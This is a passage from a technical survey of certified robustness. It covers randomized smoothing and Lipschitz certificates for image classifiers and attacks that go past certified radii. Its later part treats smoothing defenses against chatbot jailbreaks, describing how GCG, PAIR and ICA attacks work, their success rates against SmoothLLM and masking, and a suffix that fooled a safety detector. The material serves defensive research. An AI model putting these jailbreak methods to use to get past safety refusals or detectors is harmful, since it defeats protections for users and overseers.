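Brau, Piras and colleagues point out in *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026) that this certificate is deterministic and takes one run of the network. It is difficult to build an accurate network with a small known L. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson do this in *LipNeXt* (2026) with layers that preserve distances, and they scaled the design to two billion parameters.

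The next table shows some of the strongest ℓ2 results from 2025 and 2026. It also includes Carlini and colleagues' 2022 CIFAR-10 results, which are still higher than the newer smoothing results at small radii.

| Data set | ℓ2 radius | Method | Certified accuracy | Standard accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | Smoothing, Carlini and colleagues | 79.3% | 91.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.28 | Lipschitz, Hu and colleagues | 68.6% | 92.7% |
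| CIFAR-10 | 0.42 | Lipschitz, Hu and colleagues | 55.8% | 92.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.5 | Smoothing, Carlini and colleagues | 65.5% | 91.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.0 | Smoothing, Hedayatnia and colleagues | 46.6% | 75.2% |
| ImageNet | 0.14 | Lipschitz, Hu and colleagues | 41.2% | 57.0% |
| ImageNet | 0.5 | Smoothing, Hedayatnia and colleagues | 74% | 79% |
| ImageNet | 1.0 | Lipschitz, Hu and colleagues | 22.4% | 41.0% |
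| ImageNet | 1.0 | Smoothing, Hedayatnia and colleagues | 64% | 79% |
| ImageNet | 3.0 | Smoothing, Hedayatnia and colleagues | 29% | 68% |

On ImageNet at radius 1.0, smoothing certifies almost three times as many images as the Lipschitz network. The difference is too large to be sampling error, even with 100 test images. But the comparison also reflects the smoothing system's pretrained classifier and separate diffusion model, and smoothing needs thousands of runs per certificate. The Lipschitz networks are still improving with size, and their certified accuracy at radius 1.0 rose from 21.1% with one billion parameters to 22.4% with two billion.

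On ImageNet at radius 0.5, Hedayatnia and colleagues' certified accuracy of 74% is higher than the 71.1% from 2022, but the sample is too small to show a clear improvement. At radius 1.0, they lead by 64% to 54.3%, a difference of about two standard errors.

Accuracy under attack is much higher than certified accuracy. In 2023, Zekai Wang and colleagues reported that their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network was 84.86% accurate under AutoAttack at an ℓ2 limit of 0.5. This is about 19 points above the best certified accuracy in the table at that radius. The two figures come from different networks, so the gap does not measure how loose the certificate is.

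The gap is wider for ℓ∞ perturbations. On CIFAR-10, an ℓ2 certificate of radius 1.75 covers every perturbation that changes each color value by at most 8 out of 255. Sun and colleagues certified 23% of images at that radius, with a standard accuracy of 59%. Zekai Wang and colleagues reported 70.69% accuracy under AutoAttack at the same ℓ∞ limit.

*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing* reports 76.1% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ1 radius of 3.0, where the best conventional method reached 29.2%. The two figures are not comparable because the paper's certificates apply to an approximation, not to the real network's votes.

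### Limits in high dimension

Converting an ℓ2 certificate to the ℓ∞ norm divides its radius by √d, where d is the number of input values. With 100,000 votes, the largest change per value that Gaussian smoothing can certify is therefore

3.81σ / √d

This is about 7% of the noise level on CIFAR-10 and 1% on a 224 by 224 color image. Certifying 8 levels on the larger image would require a σ of at least 3.2, more than three times the full range from black to white.

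Three theoretical papers from 2020 show that changing the noise distribution does not stop ℓ∞ certification from getting harder as the input dimension d grows. Kumar and colleagues proved that for a broad class of distributions that add independent noise to every value, the largest certifiable ℓ∞ radius shrinks in proportion to 1/√d, as it does for Gaussian noise. Blum and colleagues proved that any noise distribution that guarantees an ℓ∞ radius of ε for all base classifiers must have a variance that grows in proportion to d·ε² in almost every pixel. Yang and colleagues proved a similar limit for every method that uses only label frequencies under noise.

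These results do not rule out ℓ∞ certificates that use more information about the classifier, such as its Lipschitz constant. They also do not imply that ℓ∞ guarantees must get worse as image resolution increases. By Cohen and colleagues' averaging argument, a higher-resolution image can tolerate proportionally more noise.

High dimension can also hurt ℓ2 certificates if the region that f assigns to a class is compact. Suppose that f gives the correct label everywhere within a distance of 13 from a CIFAR-10 image and a different label everywhere else, so that no perturbation shorter than 13 can fool it. Noise at σ = 0.25 has a length close to 13.9 in almost every draw, so almost every noisy copy lands outside the region, and the smoothed classifier mislabels the image even without an attack. With 3,072 values per image, this happens once σ exceeds about 1/55 of the region's radius, whereas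 in one dimension σ would have to exceed about 1.5 times the radius.

*Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing* (2020) analyzes this shrinking for bounded regions and for cones. The narrower the cone, the less noise it takes to make the class disappear from the smoothed classifier. Classes with compact or narrow regions therefore lose images to neighboring classes first, and a moderate fall in overall accuracy can hide a large loss in a few classes. This geometric analysis does not determine the size of the effect in trained networks, whose regions have irregular shapes and can widen when the network trains on noise.

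### How average certified radius can mislead

Many papers summarize a smoothed classifier by its average certified radius, which is the mean radius over all test images, with misclassified images counted as zero. Sun and colleagues showed in 2024 that a useless classifier can score higher on this measure than a good one.

Take a test set with two equally common classes and σ = 1. One classifier gives the same label to every input. It is wrong on half of the images, but its vote on the other half is unanimous. A second classifier labels 90% of the noisy copies of every image correctly, so its vote is right on all of them. The average certified radius depends on the number of copies:

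| Noisy copies | Same label for every input | 90% correct on every image |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.565 | 0.544 |
| 100 | 0.750 | 0.756 |
| 200 | 0.913 | 0.909 |

The constant classifier keeps the higher average with more than 200 copies. Its average grows without limit as the number of copies increases, while the other classifier's average can never exceed 1.28.

Because Φ⁻¹ rises steeply near 1, raising the correct class's share from 99% to 99.9% adds about as much certified radius as raising it from zero to 76%. Raising it from 10% to 49% adds nothing. Anyone who trains for a high average radius therefore has a reason to neglect difficult images. Sun and colleagues give the example of a face recognition system that scores well but never learns certain faces.

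To test whether neglecting hard images is enough to achieve a high average certified radius, researchers changed Gaussian training in three ways. They discarded the images that the network found hard, sampled the easiest ones more often, and replaced some of the random noise with noise of the same length that caused the network to misclassify the image. On CIFAR-10, the modified training produced a higher average certified radius than any of the specialized methods they compared. At σ = 1.0, the average rose from 0.534 with ordinary Gaussian training to 0.844. Certified accuracy at radius 2.0 rose from 6.0% to 20.6%, but standard accuracy fell from 51.5% to 42.0%.

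Neglecting hard images was not always harmful. At σ = 0.25, discarding them without the other two changes lowered standard accuracy only from 81.3% to 81.2% and raised certified accuracy at radius 0.5 from 50.0% to 53.7%. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that the specialized training methods have made real progress at large radii, but they object to claims of overall improvement based on average certified radius. In their survey of papers from 2020 to 2024, ten claimed a new record with a modified model, and seven of those relied on average certified radius alone.

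They recommend reporting the best certified accuracy at each radius when the number of copies and the confidence level are fixed. When these vary, they recommend publishing the distribution of the correct class's vote share over the test images. A model that has more images than another above every share from 50% to 100% is better at every radius, however many copies the evaluator draws.

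## Attacks and certificates tested on the same image classifiers

Researchers can measure a smoothed classifier's robustness on the same image with both a certificate and an attack. The certified radius R is a lower bound on the distance to the nearest image that the classifier labels differently, and the smallest perturbation that any attack finds is an upper bound.

### Attacks beyond the certified radius

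Cohen and colleagues compared attacks with certificates on an ImageNet classifier with noise level σ = 0.25. They took images that the classifier labeled correctly and certified them with 99% confidence. They then attacked these images using projected gradient descent (PGD) with 20 steps and 1,000 noise draws per step. The attack succeeded on 17% of the images when the perturbation was limited to 1.5 times each image's certified radius, and on 53% when the limit was twice the radius.

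If the base classifier had been the worst case in the proof, a perturbation barely longer than R would have changed the prediction on every image. Where the correct class started with 99% of the vote, its share would have fallen to 12% at 1.5R and 1% at 2R. So for most images, either the network was far from the worst case or the attack missed adversarial examples that exist. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that their attack, which averaged losses, did not optimize for the attacker's real goal.

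Salman and colleagues corrected this with the score-averaging attack described earlier. Their own models' certified accuracy was higher than the accuracy of Cohen's models under attack, which proves, apart from sampling error, that the new models are more robust. Comparing attack results for both sets of models could not have proved this, because a model can be harder to attack without being more robust.

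In *Et Tu Certifications*, Cullen, Liu and colleagues (2023) designed an attack that uses the certificates. While the label is still correct, each step is longer than the certified radius at the current image, because a shorter step could not change the label. Once the attack reaches a wrong label, it computes the certified radius there and moves back toward the original image by slightly less than that distance. This move cannot change the wrong label, so the attack can repeat it to shorten the perturbation. An attack counts as successful only if the wrong class leads by a statistically clear margin, which rules out cases where the system would abstain.

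The table compares this attack with PGD. The last two columns cover only the images on which each attack succeeded.

| Data set | σ | Attack | Success rate | Median ℓ2 size | Excess over certified radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.5 | Certificate-aware | 91% | 0.83 | 56% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.5 | PGD | 92% | 0.92 | 72% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.0 | Certificate-aware | 96% | 1.26 | 56% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.0 | PGD | 99% | 1.46 | 77% |
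| ImageNet | 0.5 | Certificate-aware | 63% | 1.14 | 127% |
| ImageNet | 0.5 | PGD | 82% | 2.05 | 211% |
| ImageNet | 1.0 | Certificate-aware | 52% | 1.43 | 157% |
| ImageNet | 1.0 | PGD | 91% | 3.42 | 188% |

On CIFAR-10, the nearest adversarial example typically lies between the certified radius R and about 1.6R. AutoAttack did far worse there than the new attack or PGD, with perturbations almost six times R. The ImageNet figures are harder to interpret because the new attack failed on many images where PGD succeeded, so its smaller perturbations may partly reflect an easier set of images.

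### Where the gap comes from

Part of the gap arises because the theorem uses only the vote shares at one point, so it must hold for the worst base classifier consistent with them. Sampling widens the gap because CERTIFY, with 100,000 noisy copies and 99% confidence, cannot return a radius above about 3.9σ. If only one noisy copy in a billion gets a different label, the exact vote share would give a radius of 6.0σ, so an attack at 1.5 times the reported radius, or 5.9σ, must fail.

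The rest of the gap comes from weak attacks. As σ rose, the excess on ImageNet grew from 127% to 157%, and Cullen and colleagues suggest this is because the certificates become looser. But the attack's success rate also fell, from 63% to 52%, so the attack may have become less effective instead.

The proof makes the quality of attacks irrelevant only within the certified radius R. Beyond R, failed attacks are the only evidence that a smoothed classifier is robust, as with a heuristic defense, so the details of the attack matter, including its use of expectation over transformation (EOT). The 47% of images that survived Cohen's attack at 2R may have adversarial examples at that distance.

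Averaging can also fail even when it targets the right quantity. Salman and colleagues tested an estimate of the gradient that needs only the network's outputs:

∇G(x) = E[ (z/σ²) · F(x + z) ]

Here F(x + z) is the network's score for the correct class on a noisy copy, z is the noise, and G is the average score. The formula is exact even if the network returns only labels, so an attacker could use it on the vote itself. In practice the attack was weak. Salman and colleagues suspect that the estimate varied too much between sets of draws. An evaluator who had tried only this attack would have overestimated the model's robustness beyond the radius.

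The noise level that gives the best certificates may also be a poor choice for stopping actual attacks. Maho, Furon and Le Merrer (2022) tested smoothing against black-box attacks in *Randomized Smoothing under Attack* and reported a major mismatch between the settings that give high certified robustness and those that defeat such attacks while preserving accuracy. Delattre and colleagues cite this work in saying that the gap between certified and empirical robustness raises doubts about smoothing in practice.

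### Converting between norms

Certificates from Gaussian smoothing use the ℓ2 norm, while the usual attack test for heuristic defenses limits the ℓ∞ norm to 8/255. As noted earlier, a change of at most s to each of d values has an ℓ2 length of at most s√d. PGD comes close to this maximum in practice, because its steps use only the sign of the gradient and push many values to the limit. The maximum lengths are as follows:

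| ℓ∞ limit | CIFAR-10 (3,072 values) | ImageNet at 224 × 224 (150,528 values) |
|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 0.22 | 1.52 |
| 2/255 | 0.43 | 3.04 |
| 4/255 | 0.87 | 6.09 |
| 8/255 | 1.74 | 12.17 |

An ℓ2 certificate of 0.5 therefore does not cover the usual ℓ∞ test on either data set. It covers ℓ∞ changes of up to 2.3 levels per value on CIFAR-10 and a third of a level on ImageNet.

A third of a level is less than the smallest possible change to a value in an 8-bit image, but the certificate still covers many changes that can be made to such an image. An attacker who changes values by one level each would have to alter more than 16,000 of the 150,528 values to exceed an ℓ2 length of 0.5. However, changing a single color value from its minimum of 0 to its maximum of 1 has a length of 1.0, so the certificate does not cover every change to even one value.

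The conversion is just as unfavorable in the other direction. A certificate for ℓ∞ changes of up to 8/255 covers all ℓ2 changes only up to length 8/255, or about 0.03, because an ℓ2 attacker may concentrate the whole change in one value. A model that passes one test can fail the other, and neither result shows which model is more robust overall.

For small ℓ∞ limits, the guarantee converted from ℓ2 can still be competitive. Salman and colleagues certified 68.2% of CIFAR-10 images against ℓ∞ changes of up to 2/255 by using an ℓ2 radius of 0.435. Interval bound propagation, a method designed for the ℓ∞ norm, certified 50.0%. On ImageNet, they report 38.2% at 1/255, based on an ℓ2 radius of 1.5. The conversion requires a radius of 1.52, so this figure is slightly too high.

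### What a certificate means for an image received in use

A deployed system can check each image it receives and answer only if the certified radius is at least ε, the largest change the attacker can make. Any answer it gives then matches the classifier's prediction for the unaltered original. Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023), in *Is Certifying $\ell_p$ Robustness Still Worthwhile?*, prove this for certificates in general.

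If the classifier would have mislabeled the original, the certified answer is wrong too. Mangal and colleagues also prove that certified accuracy is a lower bound on accuracy under attack, assuming no permitted change alters the true label. This assumption is reasonable only if ε is small enough.

An attacker can also try to make the check fail. Mangal and colleagues note that a failed check gives no guarantee and that attackers can exploit such failures to make a model less useful. The second proof of the smoothing theorem limits this attack because it implies that moving an image by a distance d can reduce its certified radius by at most d, apart from sampling error. An unaltered image needs a radius of at least 2ε to be sure of passing the check after any permitted attack. If its radius is between ε and 2ε, the attacker cannot change the label but may be able to force a refusal.

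The ImageNet model with σ = 0.5 from the benchmark section certified the correct label for 45.8% of images at radius 0.5 and for 37.2% at radius 1.0. Against an attacker limited to radius 0.5, its smoothed classifier is certain to label 45.8% of the images correctly, but a system that checks every received image is certain to answer correctly on only 37.2%.

### Wrong labels with large certificates

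An attacker who ignores the norm limit can obtain a certificate for a wrong label. Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein (2020), in *Breaking certified defenses*, did this with a method called Shadow Attack. For a chosen wrong label y′, it looks for the perturbation δ that minimizes

L̄(x + δ, y′) + λ₁·C(δ) + λ₂·TV(δ) + λ₃·D(δ)

L̄ is the average loss for the wrong label over 400 noisy copies, so a low value means most copies get that label. The other terms keep the change inconspicuous but allow its ℓ2 length to be large. C penalizes large average shifts in each color channel, TV penalizes differences between neighboring pixels, and D penalizes changes that differ between the color channels. The changes resemble soft shadows or highlights. In one example, the smoothed classifier labeled an altered image of a black swan as a hook and issued a large certificate.

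The mean certified radii were as follows:

| Data set | σ | Natural images | Shadow Attack images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.5 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.0 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| ImageNet | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| ImageNet | 0.5 | 0.61 | 0.38 |
| ImageNet | 1.0 | 1.04 | 0.64 |

Ghiasi and colleagues write that the altered images had larger certified radii on average than natural ones. This holds for CIFAR-10, but on ImageNet the radii were about equal at the lowest noise level and clearly smaller at the other two. To save computation, they tried only ten wrong labels per ImageNet image, so trying more might have produced larger radii.

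The certificates are valid despite the paper's title, as Ghiasi and colleagues acknowledge. If the original image has a certified radius of R and the altered image has a certified radius of R′ for a different label, their certified balls cannot overlap, because a point in both would need two labels. The attacker must therefore have moved the image by at least R + R′. In one ImageNet example, the original had a radius of 0.13 and the altered image had 0.24, so the perturbation was at least 0.37 long. The altered image's certificate was correct because it ruled out only label changes from perturbations shorter than 0.24.

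The experiment shows that people may fail to notice changes much larger than the certified radius, and that a large radius is not evidence that a label is correct.

### Whether certified robustness amounts to security

Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that certified robustness does not yet imply security. Their main argument is that incorrect labels can have certificates just as correct ones can, so one cannot tell from the existence of a certificate whether someone has attacked the input.

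This is right about correctness, but a defender does not always need to detect an attack. If the attacker cannot exceed ε and the certificate at the received image is at least ε, no attack can have changed the answer. Cullen and colleagues accept this in the position paper. The disagreement is about whether a defender can ever know that an attacker will stay within such a limit. The operator of a public website that accepts any image usually has no reason to think so.

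The evidence does not support their further claim that the absence of a certificate is the only reliable information a practitioner can act on. Smoothing often gives small radii to ordinary images, and a conservative method can fail to certify an image that has no adversarial example nearby. A small radius is not a dependable warning sign either, since the Shadow Attack images had larger radii than natural images on CIFAR-10.

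A second objection is that the certificate doesn't cover some attacks, such as rotations or perturbations measured in another norm. The position paper's claim that an attacker who can switch norms can "negate" a certificate is too strong, because the conversion above still gives some protection in the new norm. On large images, though, that protection is often too little to matter.

Mangal and colleagues, like Carlini's group in 2019, defend norm limits as a minimum requirement. They add that nobody can write a general definition of "looks the same" that is precise enough for a proof. A second neural network could judge similarity, but an attacker might fool both networks at once. Researchers can adapt the same methods to some other changes, for example by limiting the angle of a rotation instead of the change to each pixel. These are better reasons to study certificates than to rely on a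 certificate alone.

The position paper also warns that certificates help attackers, citing the certificate-aware attack of 2023. On CIFAR-10, that attack's median perturbation was 10% to 14% smaller than PGD's. However, the attack works only outside the certified radius, and attackers who know the model and σ can compute the certificates themselves. Withholding certificates can therefore hinder an attacker only if the model is secret. Cullen and colleagues recommended in 2023 that such systems return only the label, because anyone who knows σ can compute the radius from the vote shares. They did not test this, and expected that a determined attacker could still build a substitute model.

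The position paper's broadest criticism is that certificates may amount to "security theater", because people who hear of a guarantee may neglect other protections. To the objection that partial protection is better than none, it replies that a false sense of security could outweigh the benefit. The paper doesn't measure whether people behave this way, but it points to studies of how people understand differential privacy as a model for such research. It also calls for comparisons of how much computation different types of certificate require, tests on more realistic data, and ways to explain what a radius means for a particular application.

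Mangal and colleagues' strongest reply is that certifying each received input protects every answer against all attacks within the limit, including attacks not yet invented. But they consider smoothing too slow for this and favor networks with a known Lipschitz constant, which need only one run per certificate. Smoothing certificates are easier to use for measuring robustness before deployment than for checking every query.

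## Randomized defenses for language models

Developers train chatbots to refuse harmful requests. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a chatbot to answer such a request. Some automated attacks, such as GCG, append a suffix of mostly meaningless characters to the request. Others, such as PAIR, use a second language model to reword the request until the chatbot complies. Since 2023, researchers have tried to stop both kinds of attack with defenses based on randomized smoothing. These defenses make noisy copies of the prompt, run a model on each and combine the results.

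Gaussian noise does not suit text, because text is made of discrete symbols. Researchers therefore measure an attack by its ℓ0 norm, which here is the number of characters or tokens (words or parts of words) it changes.

### Adding noise to a prompt

Random masking hides each token with a fixed probability β. Random replacement swaps each token, with the same probability, for a random one from the model's vocabulary. *SmoothLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023) changes characters instead, by inserting random ones, replacing those at random places, or overwriting one continuous block. The noise covers the whole prompt because the defender does not know where an adversarial suffix begins. The chatbot answers each of N noisy copies, a judge program labels every answer as harmful or harmless, and the system returns one of the answers with the majority label.

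Without a defense, GCG succeeded on 98% of harmful requests to Vicuna and 51% of those to Llama 2, two open models. SmoothLLM, using random character replacement and more than six copies, reduced GCG's success rate to below 1% on both. PAIR's prompts read like ordinary language and were harder to stop. SmoothLLM only halved PAIR's success rate on Vicuna and GPT-4. The defense multiplies the number of model runs by the number of copies, N. With 20 copies and 5% of the characters changed, Llama 2's accuracy on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, fell from 76.7% to 70.3%.

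Later methods try to keep the prompt readable. *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024) replaces character noise with paraphrases and summaries. *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (Lin, Niu and colleagues, 2026) adds noise and then repairs the text, for example with a spelling check or a paraphrase. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) masks or replaces tokens and restores them with a text diffusion model, much as DiffPure does for images.

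### What one strong attack found

Chen and colleagues tested seven defenses with an attack that had full access to the defended system and could append 20 tokens to each of 50 harmful requests. Four of the defenses were deterministic. One filters out improbable text, and the other three add safety instructions or examples to the prompt. The table gives the share of requests that the chatbot still refused:

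| Model | Deterministic defenses | Random replacement | Random masking | SmoothLLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 0% | 82% | 86% | 62% |
| Llama-2-7B | 0% to 2% | 86% | 88% | 68% |
| Llama-3-8B | 0% | 82% | 80% | 64% |

The judge checked only for phrases typical of refusals, so an answer without one counted as a successful attack even if it contained nothing harmful. The filter for improbable text kept refusals at 98% when the attacker computed the suffixes against undefended Vicuna, but refusals fell to zero when the attacker could take the filter into account.

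Chen and colleagues designed the attack for deterministic defenses, and against strong randomness it did not converge reliably even in 1,000 steps, so they do not conclude that the randomized defenses are safe. Random masking scored higher than SmoothLLM, which they think is probably because it is harder to attack rather than more robust. The 62% to 88% figures are therefore upper bounds, and the true values may be far lower, as they were for the random image transformations and DiffPure.

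They also give an example of what the attack missed. When they added "do not answer this question" to a request for bomb-making instructions, a safety detector protected by random masking labeled the prompt safe. This shows that a short suffix can change the detector's output. It is weaker evidence about the figures in the table, which count the chatbot's refusals, because a chatbot that obeyed the suffix would refuse. Nobody has shown how far a better attack would lower those figures.

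Robey and colleagues built an adaptive attack on SmoothLLM by optimizing suffixes against a differentiable substitute for it. The attack was no stronger than one optimized against the undefended model. They took this as a sign of robustness, but the adaptive attack may simply have been poorly designed.

A much simpler attack, ICA, did better in Chen and colleagues' tests. ICA is a fluent attack that puts a few worked examples in the prompt and is not optimized against the defense. Vicuna refused 66% of the ICA prompts when undefended, 30% with random masking, and 16% with random replacement, so the noise made the chatbot less safe.

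### SmoothLLM's guarantee and its assumption

Robey and colleagues also state a guarantee, which rests on an assumption about the attack. They call a suffix k-unstable if the jailbreak fails whenever at least k of the suffix's characters change, and succeeds otherwise. Let a be the probability that the noise changes at least k characters of the suffix in one copy. The defense then succeeds with probability

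Σ C(N, t) · aᵗ · (1 − a)^(N−t),  summed over t from ⌈N/2⌉ to N

This is the probability that at least half of the N copies are harmless. In the Llama 2 experiments, prompts averaged 168 characters, including a 95-character suffix. If the defense replaces 16 characters in each of ten copies of such a prompt, about nine of the 16 will fall in the suffix. For k = 8, a is about 78% and the defense succeeds 99% of the time. For k = 12, a is about 9% and the defense succeeds only 0.1% of the time. The guarantee depends almost entirely on k, which is a property of the attacker's suffix. If an attacker finds a suffix with a high enough k, the same formula predicts that the defense will fail.

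Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, tested the assumption on Llama 2 and Vicuna. The success rate of the attacks did not drop to zero at any particular number of changed characters. It declined exponentially, and for GCG on Llama 2 with random replacement they fitted the curve

success rate ≈ 0.292 · e^(−0.376k) + 0.013

which levels off at 1.3%. They therefore propose a weaker assumption: once the noise changes k or more characters of the suffix, the jailbreak succeeds with probability at most ε. With ε = 5%, the curve gives k = 6, and they recommend ten copies for a defense that succeeds at least 95% of the time.

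This version fits the data better, but it still only summarizes attacks that someone has already run. Kumarappan and Mehrotra assume an attacker who does not adapt to the defense, and they note that PAIR would require a larger k than GCG. The curve also averages over many suffixes, but the formula requires a bound for each one. If one suffix in 20 survived the noise every time and the rest never did, the average success rate would be 5%, but no number of copies would stop that one suffix.

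Lin and colleagues use the word "guaranteed" for a theorem about the vote alone. If a single noisy copy leads to a refusal with probability at least

½ + √( ln(1/ε) / (2N) )

then the majority refuses with probability at least 1 − ε. For ten copies and ε = 5%, a single copy has to lead to a refusal about 89% of the time. The theorem is correct, but it does not establish that any attacked prompt meets this condition. To link the condition to the amount of noise, Lin and colleagues assume that the refusal rate rises at least in proportion to the noise, and they call the rate of increase a Lipschitz constant. But such a constant is only an upper limit on change, so it cannot ensure that the refusal rate rises at all.

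### A certificate for random masking

Random masking allows the same kind of certificate as for images, and the proof is short. Let f be a detector that gives each text a score between 0 (safe) and 1 (harmful), and let the smoothed score g(x) be the average of f over randomly masked copies of the prompt x. Suppose g(x) = pA and an attacker replaces d tokens.

With probability β^d, the mask hides all d of the changed positions. The original and the attacked prompt then produce exactly the same masked texts with the same probabilities, so f's scores on them are the same too. In the remaining cases, which have probability 1 − β^d, at least one changed token is visible and nothing is known about f's answer. These cases can contribute at most 1 − β^d to the original score pA, so the cases where the mask hides every change must contribute at least pA − (1 − β^d). They contribute the same amount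 to the attacked prompt's score, and the other cases cannot make that score lower. Therefore

g(attacked prompt) ≥ pA − (1 − β^d)

Suppose that β = 0.9, pA = 0.95, and the system flags a prompt as harmful when the score is at least 0.5:

| Changed tokens, d | Probability that the mask hides all of them | Lowest possible score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.0% | 0.850 |
| 2 | 81.0% | 0.760 |
| 3 | 72.9% | 0.679 |
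| 4 | 65.6% | 0.606 |
| 5 | 59.0% | 0.540 |
| 6 | 53.1% | 0.481 |

The certificate covers at most five changed tokens, and would cover at most six even with pA = 1. With a threshold of 0.5, any β below one half certifies nothing, because a single changed token would be visible in most copies.

The bound assumes that an attack succeeds on every copy that shows a changed token, but real attacks are often less effective. *RobustMask* (2025), which applies masking to text-ranking models, points out that an attack usually fails when only some of its changed words remain visible.

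Heavy masking suits tasks in which a few words reveal the answer. *MaskPure* (2024) reports results for an earlier masking method on AG News, a collection of news stories sorted by topic. With 90% of the words hidden, the method was 91.1% accurate, and more than half of the stories had labels certified to stay correct with up to five words changed. With 40% hidden, accuracy was 96.2%, but the certificate covered only one changed word. Harmful requests are short, and their meaning depends on a few words. For a detector based on Llama-3-8B, raising β from 0.1 to 0.9 cut the average certified radius from 1.82 tokens to 0.12.

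Training can help a model handle missing words. In *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) keep a random subset of k tokens, hide the rest and fine-tune the model on the resulting texts. They report that their defense cut the success rate of gradient-based attacks from 84.2% to 1.2% and scored 94.1% on their measure of usefulness for harmless requests, compared with 74.3% for character noise.

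Their certificate, however, does not hold as stated. Let P₀ be the probability that none of the R changed tokens is in the visible subset. For a two-way vote, Cheng and colleagues certify R changes if

pA − pB > 1 − 2P₀

where pA and pB are the vote shares of the winner and the loser. Since pB = 1 − pA, this is the same as pA − (1 − P₀) > 0. By the masking argument, the left side is the winner's lowest possible share after the attack, and it has to exceed one half, not zero. Suppose the defense shows half of the tokens, the winner has 60% of the vote, and the attacker changes one token. The stated condition certifies the prompt, although the winner's share could fall to 10%.

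### Certification as a knapsack problem

Chen and colleagues treat masking, random replacement and Gaussian noise as cases of one optimization problem, the fractional knapsack problem. In this problem, one fills a bag from items that each have a weight and a value, and may take part of an item. Each possible noisy text z is an item. Its weight is the probability that noise turns the original prompt into z, and its value is the probability that noise turns the attacked prompt into z. As in the Gaussian proof, an opponent designs the detector, here by giving each item a score between 0 and 1, which is the fraction of it that goes into the bag. The total weight in the bag must equal pA, the known smoothed score of the original prompt. The opponent minimizes the total value in the bag, which is the attacked prompt's score.

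The opponent again takes items in increasing order of value-to-weight ratio until their total weight reaches pA. With Gaussian noise, these items form a half-space, and the calculation gives Cohen and colleagues' theorem.

Masking produces only two groups of texts. Texts that show a changed position have a ratio of 0, because the attacked prompt cannot produce them, and their total weight is 1 − β^d. Texts that hide every changed position have a ratio of 1. The opponent takes the whole first group, which adds nothing to the probability under the attacked prompt, and has to fill the remaining pA − (1 − β^d) from the second, which is the bound derived above.

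Random replacement produces more groups. For one changed token, β = 0.25 and a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, they are as follows:

| Token at the changed position | Weight (original prompt) | Value (attacked prompt) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original token | 0.75 | 0.000005 | 0.000007 |
| Any third token | 0.249995 | 0.249995 | 1 |
| The attacker's token | 0.000005 | 0.75 | about 150,000 |

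If pA = 0.95, the opponent takes all of the first group and 0.20 of the second, so the attacked score is at least 0.200005, compared with 0.20 for masking. Chen and colleagues prove that for the same pA, random replacement never certifies fewer tokens than masking, except at extremely high noise levels, and that the difference vanishes as the vocabulary grows. In principle, replacement has one advantage. Because its noise can turn any prompt into any other of the same length, a perfect score of pA = 1 would certify every substitution, but no finite sample can establish such a score.

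For any number d of changed tokens, the program does not have to list every possible text, because two counts determine an item's ratio: how many of the d positions differ from the original prompt, and how many differ from the attacked one. The attacker's choice of tokens makes no difference. Like the Gaussian radius, the bound is tight given pA alone. If the detector outputs only yes or no, the problem becomes stricter because the opponent must take whole items. This stricter version can give a larger certificate, but the number of items can grow exponentially, and Chen and colleagues did not use it in their experiments.

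### Certified radii for safety detectors

Chen and colleagues certified safety detectors rather than the chatbots these detectors might protect. Each detector was a language model instructed to label a request as safe or unsafe. For each of 50 harmful requests, the researchers estimated pA from a million noisy copies, with a 99% lower confidence bound. The experiments took about two weeks in total on eight H800 data-center processors.

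For random replacement with β = 0.1, the GPT-4o detector had an average certified radius of 2.02 tokens, compared with 1.02 to 1.86 for three smaller models. Chen and colleagues also certified the kind of noise SmoothLLM uses, without assuming that attacks are fragile. The average certified radius for that noise was between 2.25 and 3.84 characters, often less than one word.

In the suffix setting, the defense leaves the first ten tokens of the prompt unchanged, adds padding at the end and applies noise to everything after the tenth token. With β = 0.25, the Llama-3-8B detector had an average radius of 6.41 tokens for random replacement and 6.57 for masking. The radius counts substitutions within the noisy region and does not certify robustness to a suffix of arbitrary length. With β = 1, the radius is infinite because the detector's input retains only the first ten tokens of the prompt,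 so nothing after them can affect its answer.

All of these radii depend on a very low threshold. The system flags a prompt as harmful if the detector flags at least 0.0046% of its noisy copies. Chen and colleagues recalculated the average radius at other thresholds for detectors based on Vicuna, Llama 2 and GPT-4o, with β = 0.1:

| Share of copies needed to flag a prompt | Random masking | Random replacement |
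|---|---|---|
| 0.0046% | 1.64 | 1.63 |
| 0.1% | 1.15 | 1.11 |
| 1% | 0.89 | 0.79 |
| 10% | 0 | 0 |
| 50% | 0 | 0 |

The decline follows from the masking formula. With β = 0.1, the noise hides two changed tokens together in only 1% of copies and three in 0.1%, so the guaranteed score can't exceed those fractions. With an ordinary majority vote, none of these detectors would have a certificate for even one changed token.

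A low threshold also means the detector needs a lot of computation. An attacked prompt whose score is exactly at the threshold triggers the detector on about one noisy copy in 22,000. A system that checked 100 copies would miss the attack 99.5% of the time, and reducing the miss rate to 1% would take 100,000 copies for every prompt.

The threshold could also cause false alarms. Chen and colleagues chose it using harmless prompts for which the detector flagged none of 100,000 noisy copies. They did not test it on a separate set, and they say the result does not establish a false-alarm rate for harmless prompts in general.

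### When the attacker writes the whole prompt

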